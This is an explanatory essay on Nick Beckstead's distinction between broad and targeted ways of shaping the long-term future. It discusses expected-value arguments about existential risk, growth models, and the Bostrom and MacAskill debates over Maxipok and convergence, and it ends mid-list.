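# Nick Beckstead on broad and targeted ways of shaping the long-term future

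## What is the difference between broad and targeted ways of shaping the far future?

Nick Beckstead is a philosopher who works on how present actions affect people in the distant future. He completed a doctorate at Rutgers University in 2013 under the ethicist Larry Temkin. He was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to the *Nick Beckstead* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good). He later became a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw much of the research and funding on global catastrophic risks.

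In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that what matters most about present actions, from a global perspective, is their effect on the course of civilization over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He distinguishes between broad and targeted ways of shaping that course. Broad approaches strengthen civilization in general, through better education, faster economic growth or sounder institutions, and rely on good effects that nobody can foresee. Targeted approaches address a specific problem, such as an asteroid on course for Earth. Beckstead argues for taking the distinction seriously but does not conclude in the dissertation which approach is better.

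### The rough future-shaping argument

Beckstead builds the dissertation around an argument in five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things that humanity could do now would be expected to shift the path of that future by an amount that is "not-ridiculously-small".
4. If the future is worth that much, and people can shift it by that much, then doing what is best for its path is what matters most from a global perspective.
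5. So doing what is best for its path is what matters most.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. "Humanity" includes any valuable successors, of any species. The threshold in the third step is low enough that an action would meet it by making the future one millionth better in expectation.

The second and fourth steps depend on judgments about value, and most of the dissertation is a defence of those judgments. To make them manageable, Beckstead imagines a computer program that takes in a complete history of the world, cuts it into long periods (of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years, say), scores each period and combines the scores. Four assumptions govern how the scores combine:

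- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than a blank period in which nothing of value happens.
- Period Independence: by and large, how much a period adds to history as a whole does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- Temporal Impartiality: the value of a period does not depend on when it comes.
- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

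If the value of the future is the sum of the values of its periods, and humanity survives for *n* more periods worth *v* each, then the future is worth about *nv*. An extra one-percentage-point risk of extinction lowers the future's expected value by one percent of *nv*. A lasting change that makes every period one percent better adds the same amount, provided humanity survives. Preventing extinction is therefore one way to make a large difference to the total, and there may be others.

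Some philosophers hold that creating a happy person is in no way good, because no one would have missed out if that person had never existed. On that view, the assumption of Additionality fails. Beckstead replies that such views have very implausible implications about human extinction. He supports Period Independence with an example in which world leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a huge and happy civilization flourished long ago in a region of spacetime that nobody can reach. It would be odd for the leaders to conclude that the system now matters much less, but that can follow if good periods count for less once there have been enough of them.

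Beckstead's claims here are about how good outcomes are. He sets aside questions about what people are obliged to do, including how much the present generation must sacrifice, how the far future weighs against special obligations or justice, and whether people may pursue causes they care about personally. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) later drew the same distinction between axiological claims, about the value of outcomes, and deontic claims, about what people ought to do. "Strong longtermism" is now the usual name for the position, and *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, cites Beckstead's dissertation as a statement of it. Beckstead also doesn't want everyone to think about the far future all the time. A financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every transaction, and altruists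 might likewise do more for the far future by attending to something nearer. He is not highly confident in the thesis, but he thinks that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it less credence than they should.

### Proximate benefits, faster development and changes of trajectory

Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The child's better life is what Beckstead calls a proximate benefit, one that is fairly short-run and predictable. The child also grows up to be a more productive worker, the parents have time for other things, and the school spends less on special teaching. Those changes affect other people, who affect others in turn, and Beckstead calls these spreading consequences ripple effects.

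Beckstead uses the idea of the world's development trajectory to describe where ripple effects lead. The trajectory is a rough summary of how wealth, technology, science, culture and happiness change over time, and one can picture it as a set of graphs with time along the bottom. Many ripple effects speed up development, which shifts the curves slightly to the left. For example, the cured child's country grows a little faster, and some inventions arrive a little sooner. A trajectory change instead alters the shape of the curves.

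Edison's light bulb is an example of speeding up. If Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later, so the most obvious gains were the proximate benefits and the earlier arrival of electric light. By contrast, the men who deliberated over the US Constitution could easily have produced a different document. The one they chose still affects government policy, and its legal and historical position makes it hard to amend, so the choice partly reinforces itself.

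Social scientists call this path dependence. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, a layout that happened to be convenient for making typewriters. Many people learned it, it helps for everyone to use the same layout, and switching would now be hard even if another were better. Beckstead has in mind much longer-lasting effects. These would range from very small ones, such as the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin, to the extreme case of preventing an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential).

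Lasting effects are hard to achieve because later people can usually fix their own problems. If a fault will still be visible and easy to repair in 200 years, repairing it today only fixes it sooner. Beckstead sees two main exceptions. Values may shift so that later people no longer see the fault as one, or a convention may become so entrenched that replacing it takes more effort than it is worth. He roughly estimates that, ripple effects aside, trajectory changes matter far more than proximate benefits or faster development.

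### The spectrum from broad to targeted

"Broad" and "targeted" describe how someone tries to shape the far future, while the earlier distinctions concern the kind of difference an action makes. In Beckstead's words, broad approaches "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects". Targeted approaches aim at a more specific effect on the far future, or at a relatively narrow class of ripple effects.

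Broad and targeted approaches are two ends of a spectrum. Improving education for talented youth is very broad, because some of the students will presumably do something important, but nobody can say who or what. Preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth is very targeted. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between, because the teacher has a particular kind of benefit in mind but cannot know when the lesson will matter.

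Both broad and targeted work can reduce existential risk, and both can shape the far future in other ways. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids near Earth, and Beckstead points out that whatever sped up technological progress in general also helped them do it sooner. People who advanced science and industry with no thought of asteroids therefore reduced an existential risk by very broad means. Targeted work can aim at a trajectory change that has nothing to do with extinction. For example, someone at the framing of a constitution could see that the decision might have lasting effects and try to influence a particular clause.

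Targeted approaches tend to suit existential risks, and broad ones smaller trajectory changes. It makes sense to ask in detail which existential risks are largest and how to reduce each one. Beckstead thinks this method is less promising for smaller trajectory changes, because there are so many possibilities and few look significant in advance. No one could have predicted the lasting influence of Jesus's life, for example. The stakes of the US Constitution were clear, but it would still have been hard to know beforehand which measures to push for. Promising ways to bring about smaller changes may therefore be very indirect, such as improving schooling, moral upbringing, science, or the political system.

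### Paths and steps

The word "broad" soon came to cover several ideas. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, listed six contrasts that people might have in mind, including a long versus a short path to impact, many versus few possible paths, and a plan that works in a wide variety of futures versus only one. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Comment on 'What is a "broad intervention"'*, replied with simpler terms, using "indirect" and "direct" for long and short paths, and "broad" and "narrow" (or "targeted") for many and few paths.

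The EA Forum's reference page *Broad vs. narrow interventions* gives an example of each. Distributing bed nets is narrow because it works along one path with three steps: a charity distributes the nets, families hang them up, and the nets protect sleepers from mosquitoes. Promoting peace is broad because it could reduce existential risk along countless paths, such as fewer crises between nuclear powers or readier cooperation between governments against a pandemic, and each path involves a long sequence of events.

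How broad an activity is depends on its goal. The Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, could reasonably count as either targeted or broad. If the goal is to save lives this year, the nets are targeted because they have one short path to it. If the goal is a better far future, they are broad because they contribute only indirectly, by many long paths, through what survivors and their descendants go on to do. Wiblin classifies the charity as broad, taking its goal to be general human empowerment.

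Separating paths from steps also helps identify plans with many steps and only one path, which a single scale from broad to targeted obscures. Cotton-Barratt is particularly suspicious of such plans because one mistake anywhere in the reasoning can make the whole plan fail. If a plan has ten steps and each is 90% likely to succeed given the success of the ones before it, the plan has about a 35% chance of succeeding. With three independent plans of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72%.

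Having many paths to a good outcome helps less when they all depend on the same uncertain step. Wiblin's example is better forecasting. There may be many ways to improve humanity's ability to forecast, but having many ways wouldn't help if the improvement turned out to do harm. Most real plans also combine broad and targeted elements. A campaign to reform education policy must first change the law, which could then lead to benefits in many different ways.

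Counting paths is not exactly the same as applying Beckstead's definition, which depends on how specific and foreseeable the intended effects are. Someone might have several well-understood routes to one specific goal. In practice the two usually go together, since a good education, for example, could improve the far future in too many ways for anyone to list.

### What Beckstead concludes

Beckstead says in his dissertation that nobody knows how broad or targeted the best ways of shaping the far future are, because nobody has a good measure of how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach or how good they are on balance. In the chapter that makes the main case, he says again that he takes no position on the question.

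Beckstead explains why the choice between broad and targeted approaches matters. Most people judge a good deed by its proximate benefits. Anyone who accepts the rough future-shaping argument and still judges this way is in effect assuming that the ripple effects of everyday good works do more for the far future than the best targeted attempts. If that assumption is right, common sense about doing good needs only moderate revision, mainly closer attention to which good works have the most valuable ripple effects. If it is wrong, common sense may be badly mistaken about what matters most. In a July 2013 interview, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser asked Beckstead what he wished he had included. Among other things, Beckstead wished he had said more about how altruists should act once they accept the argument. He had said less about this partly because he expected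 readers to complain that it "isn't philosophy".

Beckstead calls reducing existential risk "potentially the most attractive" way of trying to shape the far future, and gives four reasons. It doesn't require a detailed picture of the far future, since people can't benefit from anything if humanity has died out. There are real threats. Markets, governments and philanthropists have no strong incentive to address them. And work on small, hypothetical risks may look relatively unimportant by ordinary standards, so others are more likely to have left good opportunities untouched. He adds that so much of the dissertation is about existential risk because it is easy to explain, though that isn't evidence that the work does more good.

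These four reasons support reducing existential risk but leave largely open how to do it. Someone who found them all convincing could still try to reduce it by building better institutions. Beckstead also doesn't treat existential risk as the only thing worth working on, because a small positive trajectory change might be much easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe.

Readers nonetheless often think the dissertation is a case for broad work, probably because of one passage. In it, someone in 1500 reads a novel featuring a telephone and resolves to help the people of the future communicate quickly over long distances. Becoming a teacher or resisting political and religious threats to science would have made more sense than drafting telephone designs, which would have been useless. On the EA Forum page, the passage appears among arguments that history favours broad interventions.

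In the dissertation, the telephone story has a much narrower purpose. Beckstead is discussing fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than any finite good. He asks whether a fanatic would have to live very differently from other people, and suggests perhaps not, because the best way to pursue infinite value may be to help our descendants survive and flourish until they can look for it themselves. The telephone stands for infinite value, and he says the story depends on three conditions. Future people must want the thing if it is possible at all, they must be much better able to produce it, and there must be no very effective way to work on it directly now.

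An asteroid due in fifty years doesn't meet two of those conditions. People can already search for asteroids and could probably deflect one, and if the impact killed everyone, there would be no later, better-equipped generation to deal with the problem. Beckstead gives broad work some support in the dissertation, where he warns against assuming that targeted efforts always beat ordinary good works with large ripple effects. But he says only that the best approaches could be very broad or very targeted.

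## How much could ordinary good works matter for the far future?

Ripple effects could matter a great deal if they compound, and economic growth is the best evidence that some of them do. Many economies have grown fairly steadily over the last 200 years. Beckstead suggests that this may be explained by chains of human empowerment, in which an invention, a trade or a moral improvement makes some people more capable and they then help others. If those economies had been larger at the start, the extra resources would plausibly have grown at a similar rate. At 2% a year, an extra $100 of output becomes about $5,200 after 200 years.

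Economists rely on the same idea in instrumental discounting. They count a later benefit for less than an earlier one because people can use the earlier one in the meantime, not because later people matter less. The idea implies that most of the good a doctor does by restoring the child's sight lies in the effects on future generations. It also changes how good deeds compare. Hospice care and anaesthetics for animals have predictable short-run benefits, but Beckstead thinks that improving people's computers arguably has much larger ripple effects. He came to see reducing suffering on factory farms as much less important, relative to other things, because he believes it does little to shape the far future.

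Growth at 2% can't last on the timescales that interest Beckstead. After 10,000 years it would multiply output by about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If ordinary good works have enormous value over millions of years, they must make a lasting difference to something other than economic growth. Beckstead's main candidate is an effect on the chance that civilization survives.

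### Expected years of civilization

Beckstead first estimates how long the future might be. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and he thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. By then our descendants might have settled planets around other stars, and some stars will burn for as long as 100 trillion years. A civilization spread over many planets would be very hard to destroy, so he gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion years if it survives the first billion. Multiplying 1% by 1% by 100 trillion years gives an expected future of 10 billion years.

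Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years. Beckstead compares this with an imagined dramatic worldwide victory that makes the present century go twice as well. If we ignore ripple effects and assume future centuries are about as good as this one, that victory would be worth one extra century, a hundredth as much.

But Beckstead doesn't think ordinary good works should be left aside, because faster development could affect the risk of extinction. For illustration, he assumes a 1% chance that major nuclear powers go to war in the coming century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. The risk of extinction by this route is then one in a million. If the world developed slightly faster and got through the period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk might fall by a hundredth,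 which is a reduction of one in 100 million. That reduction is worth 100 expected years.

Beckstead calls this a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on the inputs:

| Assumption | Expected years from cutting extinction risk by one in a million | Expected years from developing one year faster |
|---|---|---|
| Beckstead's figures | 10,000 | 100 |
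| 10% instead of 1% at both stages of survival | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| A 1% chance of a billion years, and no settlement of space | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% instead of 1% for each of the three nuclear probabilities | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Faster development raises the nuclear risk by a hundredth | 10,000 | −100 |

Without space settlement, doubling the value of this century would be worth ten times as much as the one-in-a-million cut in risk. The length of the future therefore matters a lot when comparing the far future with the present, but much less when comparing broad and targeted work, because the value of both is proportional to it. The comparison between broad and targeted work depends on how much each changes the risk.

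The last row reflects a concession by Beckstead, who says he is open to someone else calculating that a year's faster development would lose 100 expected years. He only thinks the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out so closely that the total is negligible. This is a reason to think that growth matters, but not yet a reason to promote it. Someone who gave a 55% chance to a gain of 100 years and a 45% chance to a loss of 100 would expect a gain of only 10 years.

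### The value of arriving sooner

Faster development would also bring better conditions sooner, whatever its effect on the risk of extinction. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out the value of this by drawing the future as a curve. The curve's height is the value of humanity at each moment, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left.

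The result depends on what happens to the end of the curve. Suppose that something outside human control, such as the Sun burning out, will end humanity on a fixed date. Then an advance of length *d* removes that much time at today's level and adds the same amount at the final level, so the gain is about (final value − present value) × *d*. The gain is large if life at the end will be much better than it is now, and close to zero if it will be about the same.

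Now suppose that humanity will destroy itself with some future technology. Advancing all progress by a year also brings that technology a year closer. History would be the same except for the loss of one year at today's level, so the advance makes the future slightly worse, provided life today is good overall. Ord adds that this could change if the advance let humanity avoid some of the risk it would have faced during the missing year.

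Neither result includes the length of the future, which is why a pure advance compares badly with reducing existential risk. If humanity could last a million years, most of them at a high level, a one-year advance with a fixed end date would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in near-term survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable. With Beckstead's 10 billion expected years, the same advance would be worth only a one-in-ten-billion improvement. The effect on nuclear risk in Beckstead's example is 100 times larger than that.

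Ord discusses two cases in which progress would have more long-term value. In the first, value grows exponentially until the end, so making progress arrive earlier would improve every future moment by the same percentage. He doubts that value can grow this way for long, since there are physical limits even for a civilization spreading through space. The second is a permanent speed-up, in which humanity always achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. With a fixed end date, the value of the speed-up grows with the length of the future, as long as the end is better than the average. But if the speed-up would have happened anyway, bringing it about now only makes progress arrive earlier. This may be true of farming, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world.

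Ord also guesses that advancing everything by a year might take roughly a year of effort from everyone alive. This allows a very rough estimate of the value of one person's ordinary work. If a year's advance adds 100 expected years of civilization, and the future population is the same size as today's, an average person's year of work would add about 100 years of human life. With eight billion people alive, someone doing targeted work would match that by lowering the risk of extinction by about one in a billion billion. Broad work looks competitive only if growth reduces risk by far more than Beckstead supposed, or if targeted work achieves almost nothing.

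### Does faster growth make civilization safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give reasons to think that growth could reduce risk substantially. In their simplest model, each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years humanity spends there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers the total if technology eventually makes the world safe enough for long-term survival to be possible. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the end, and a temporary burst of growth makes no difference.

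In this model, a civilization that stagnates eventually goes extinct, because it keeps facing a small risk every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might then be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Beckstead's nuclear calculation has the same structure. A risk of one in a million over a century is about one in 100 million per year, and developing a year faster skips one of those years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's yearly risk much higher, at 0.1%, to match a figure in the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change. Skipping a year at that risk would add about 10 million expected years to a future of 10 billion years, compared with 100 years at the lower risk.

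A long future is possible only if the yearly risk falls, and the second part of their model suggests why it might. In it, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so they accept new dangers. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have found a similar pattern in models of pollution.

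In the model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less to people's well-being than the one before. With parameters that meet this condition, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate a 65% chance of survival from today onwards. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They conclude in the 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

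These results assume that danger comes from living with risky technologies, but it might instead come from inventing them. If each invention is equally dangerous however quickly inventions arrive, faster progress doesn't change the total risk. If several inventions at once are more dangerous than the same inventions one after another, faster progress increases the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good safety policy widens the range of cases in which speed helps, but they describe the overall effect as ambiguous.

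The results also depend on safety keeping pace. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls from a positive number to zero. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, says he is more concerned with the mix of innovation than with its speed, because markets reward new capabilities more than protection against them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cautiously concludes from earlier models of the same kind that if societies care more about safety as they grow richer, safety probably deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

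The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether the Kuznets curve applies to the most worrying risks. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model, whereas technology probably drives it in reality. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the newer model, in which more advanced technology does raise the risk directly, withstands this criticism. But they assume that a society can always make itself safer by giving up some of the gains from new technology, and that it will do so sensibly. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

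The models make it reasonable to think that growth could reduce existential risk, and by much more than in Beckstead's example. They don't show that growth is reducing it now, because that depends on whether governments are responding well to new dangers, which the models assume.

### Do the effects last?

Even a good effect might fade long before the far future. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines this objection by considering attempts to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Such an attempt stops mattering once a later event removes the difference it made, which may happen because the good state ends or because the world would have reached it by another route anyway.

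The annual chance of such events acts like a discount rate. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that something wipes out the difference, an improvement of constant size is worth about 1,000 years of benefit in expectation, even if humanity survives for billions of years. If the annual chance is one in a million, the improvement is worth about a million years of benefit.

There are good reasons to doubt that people can choose actions with lasting effects. Forecasts tend to get worse as they look further ahead, and small differences can have large and unpredictable consequences in complex systems. Tarsney finds few examples of people who correctly predicted what effects their actions would have even a few centuries later. He concludes that the case for focusing on the far future holds up well for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it relies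 heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits.

The benefits of most broad work are more prone to fading than those of preventing extinction. Making a discovery early, as with Edison's light bulb, matters less as others catch up. Extinction is very hard to reverse, because another intelligent species would have to evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. Targeted work on laws or values is easier to undo than preventing extinction, because later governments can repeal laws and later generations can abandon values.

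Broad work avoids much of the problem if it helps humanity survive a dangerous period. Suppose a richer and better-educated world avoids a nuclear war that would have killed everyone. The extra wealth may make no other difference a thousand years later, but everyone alive then will owe their existence to it. The benefit lasts as long as it would have if a targeted campaign had prevented the war.

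The effect of ordinary good works is still hard to predict. People who search for dangerous asteroids can be fairly sure that finding one reduces the risk, but people who promote economic growth need to know whether growth makes the world safer or more dangerous, which depends on disputed assumptions in the growth models. Tarsney doesn't settle the matter. He leaves strategies for speeding up progress out of his models because they move the world along faster without putting it into a new lasting state.

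### Lives in rich and poor countries

The most disputed passage in Beckstead's dissertation applies the idea of ripple effects to saving lives. He argues that saving a life in a poor country may have significantly smaller ripple effects than saving one in a rich country, because richer countries have substantially more innovation and their workers are much more economically productive. He says that saving either life is about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, but that it now seems more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal. He returns to the example later, again saying only that the difference in ripple effects "may" be substantial.

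The condition "other things being equal" excludes differences in cost, which are often very large. Tarsney cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that vitamin A supplements in poor countries save a life for roughly $3,000. If saving a life in a rich country cost $1 million, the ripple effects would have to be more than 300 times as valuable for a donor to do more good there. Beckstead doesn't say that they are, and he isn't advising donors in this passage to move aid from poor countries to rich ones. A difference in ripple effects would still matter in a choice between two equally expensive ways of saving a life.

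The argument also needs a premise that Beckstead doesn't defend, that more innovation and output are good for the far future. If faster development raises the risk of extinction, as he concedes it might, the larger ripple effects of saving a life in a rich country could be a reason to rank it lower. Even if growth helps, productivity may be a poor measure of how much a life contributes to humanity's survival. Beckstead says he discusses the effects of faster development because he found them the easiest ripple effects to think about, and that they may not be the most important. Saving lives in a poor country might make its government more stable or a regional war less likely, and a comparison of wages and patents would miss those effects.

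The same reasoning also applies within a country, where it would favour saving a productive worker over a retired neighbour. Beckstead accepts that helping people who aren't productive may have limited ripple effects. Many people would find it unfair to choose whom to save on that basis. But Beckstead's claim is only about which outcome is better, so someone could accept the ranking and still think it wrong to act on it.

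## Does uncertainty about the future favour broad work?

In a blog post of 27 May 2013, *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead leaned tentatively towards broad work. He was writing for people who had concluded from an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the best thing to do was to prevent specific existential catastrophes. Beckstead still thought such targeted work promising, but he no longer thought Bostrom's argument showed it to be the best way of improving the far future.

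### The astronomical waste argument

Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called Maxipok for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead reconstructs the argument for it in six steps:

1. Humanity's future influence is astronomically great in expectation.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
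3. If the future is worth that much, what matters most is maximizing humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are right, the best thing to do depends primarily on how actions affect existential risk.
6. So the best thing to do depends primarily on how actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead doubts the fifth step. The earlier steps show that the future matters enormously and that reducing existential risk is one way to improve it, but there may be better ways. He thinks Bostrom argues somewhat plausibly that reducing existential risk matters more in itself than proximate benefits or faster development, but he knows of no comparable argument that it matters more than other trajectory changes, such as a lasting improvement in social norms.

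Beckstead thinks the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where to work. It also matters how much effort others are already making, how hard the problem is, and what extra resources would achieve. Extinction would be a far greater loss than a missed chance to improve social norms slightly, but that alone doesn't show which to work on. Suppose one project would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and another, at the same cost, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the whole future better by one part in 10,000. The loss from extinction is 10,000 times as large as the gain the second project might bring, but the second project does 100 times as much good in expectation.

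Beckstead therefore replaces the last three steps. In his version, some actions can be expected to change the world's development trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount, and the best thing to do depends mainly on how actions change that trajectory. This version is harder to reject than the original, because preventing an existential catastrophe is itself a trajectory change. He admits it is also less focused.

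### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent Bostrom the arguments in advance and published his reply under the post. Bostrom's first objection was to the loss of focus. He wrote that anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until all that remains is "maximize expected good", which gives no guidance.

He also pointed out that existential risk already covers many trajectory changes. If humanity became permanently stuck in a state radically worse than one it could have reached, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Smaller changes matter less if the likely futures are either very good or very bad. Bostrom thought this might be roughly right, because extinction is all-or-nothing and many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best possible outcome. In that case, later generations would make most of the small improvements anyway.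 But he allowed that some things, such as global values and coordination, might vary by degree and make the long-term outcome correspondingly better or worse.

Beckstead agreed that a key question was whether surviving civilizations converge on something close to the best outcome. But he thought people would need to be highly confident of convergence before relying on the astronomical waste argument alone to prioritize reducing existential risk.

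Bostrom's last point was that Maxipok doesn't favour direct methods over indirect ones. Someone could follow it by building asteroid defences or by improving schools, and Beckstead added a note to the post saying so. Someone could also reject Maxipok and still prefer targeted work.

### Would a surviving civilization become a very good one?

The philosopher William MacAskill returned to the convergence question twelve years later in *Better Futures* (2025). He separates Surviving, the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, how good the future will be if it does. As an illustration close to his own views, he supposes an 80% chance of survival and a future that would then be 10% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good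 as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

The result depends heavily on how good a surviving civilization would become without further help. The first row below uses MacAskill's figures, and the others change only that assumption:

| Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from making surviving futures the best feasible |
|---|---|---|
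| 10% of the best feasible | 2% | 72% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 18% | 8% |

If Bostrom is right about convergence, something like the last row applies and survival is the larger problem. Even in the first row, Beckstead's warning about bigger problems applies, because a problem 36 times as large might be much more than 36 times as hard to make progress on. MacAskill accepts this. He calls tractability the strongest argument against his view and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

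In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay in the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why they doubt convergence. People with very different moral views now agree that health and wealth are valuable, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. A society that already had plenty of both would have to decide how to use them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of desires might then want very different futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to people who set out from the same spot in different directions. After ten metres they are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

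They are more hopeful about trade. If one group wanted a comfortable utopia in the Milky Way and another cared mainly about creating as much happiness as possible elsewhere, both could get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be, but the essay's arguments led him to raise this to between 5% and 10%. An estimate that moved this much on reflection isn't a firm basis for a ratio of 36 to 1, but even the higher figure is far below the confidence in convergence that step 5 needs.

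MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, apply this directly to Maxipok. Bostrom's picture of two sharply separated groups of futures is the assumption they call Dichotomy. They write *P* for the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* for the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The effect of an action on expected value is then:

(*P*new − *P*old) × *K*old + *P*new × (*K*new − *K*old)

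The first part is the gain from changing the risk, and the second is the gain from changing the quality of the future. In their main example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would permanently make the future 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If the future is otherwise worth 100 and there are no other risks, the first part is +1 and the second is −5. Maxipok implies that we should create the government, although doing so would lower expected value by 4.

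MacAskill and Assadi argue that such intermediate futures are realistic. An immortal dictator could discover what is morally best and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. Space might also be divided among groups with different values, so the total value of the future would depend on how much space each group controlled.

One commenter on a summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, objected that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a case in which it fails doesn't refute it. Critics would need to show that people do better by following some other rule. The same commenter suggested that most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another noted that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, their differences would average out and the total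 would be hard to influence, which would again make survival the main concern. A third thought rival governments would find it much easier to agree on not ending the world than on which values to make permanent.

These are good reasons to keep using Maxipok in practice, at least until someone has a better guide. But they don't justify the fifth step of the argument, which requires reducing existential risk to take priority in general.

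It is less clear that any of this helps broad work. Many of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals are targeted. They suggest, for example, letting major treaties on space resources lapse unless governments renew them, and temporarily banning the acquisition of resources in space. They can be this specific because they think they can identify some of the decisions that might become permanent, whereas Beckstead's case for broad work assumes that people mostly can't.

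### Plans that depend less on prediction

Beckstead's general principle is that the worse people are at predicting something critical to their plans, the less those plans should rely on specific predictions about it. This principle supports his suggestion in the dissertation that very indirect work, such as improving schools, may be the best way to bring about smaller trajectory changes. In the post, the principle is his main reason for leaning towards broad work.

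Beckstead says that people concerned with the far future should take broad work more seriously, though he doesn't say it is necessarily best. Targeted plans often have many speculative steps, and it can be hard to tell whether research on AI risk or geoengineering is making valuable progress. But broad plans depend on assumptions about how ordinary good deeds lead to a better trajectory, and he thinks the size of these effects is extremely hard to estimate.

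So the principle doesn't simply favour broad plans. A teacher doesn't need to know which problems the pupils will one day solve, but does need to be right that better-educated people will make the world better on balance, not just more powerful. That prediction is less specific than the ones behind most targeted plans, so it is less likely to fail because of one wrong detail. But it is still a prediction about the far future, and there is no quick way to check it.

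Historical examples seem to offer some support. In the dissertation's telephone story, someone in 1500 does more for future communication by teaching than by drawing up designs. The story fits the principle well, though Beckstead wrote it for a discussion of infinite value. The EA Forum page on broad and narrow interventions gives two similar examples. Brian Tomasik, a writer on altruism, imagines someone in 1800 trying to pick the issue that would matter most centuries later. This person would almost certainly have chosen wrongly, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and better social institutions would be valuable. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who decides that preventing the end of humanity is the most important task, and so spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more by contributing to science or economic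 growth, which eventually produced vaccines and space programmes.

These examples, though, are thought experiments chosen with hindsight, and they leave out the schools and reforms of 1500 that made no lasting difference. The growth of science that led to vaccines also led to nuclear weapons, so it is not obvious that Branwen's Englishman would have reduced existential risk by promoting it.

In a talk on 13 July 2013, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead described the choice as one between focusing on specific pivotal challenges and opportunities, and enhancing humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of them. This definition of broad work is narrower than the one in his dissertation, which included any work that relies on unforeseeable ripple effects. It also gives broad work the clearer aim of making people better at handling challenges they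 didn't expect.

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Beckstead suggested five things that often matter:

- how well placed people are to cooperate
- how intelligent individuals are
- how good their tools are, including computers, software and concepts
- how good their access to information is
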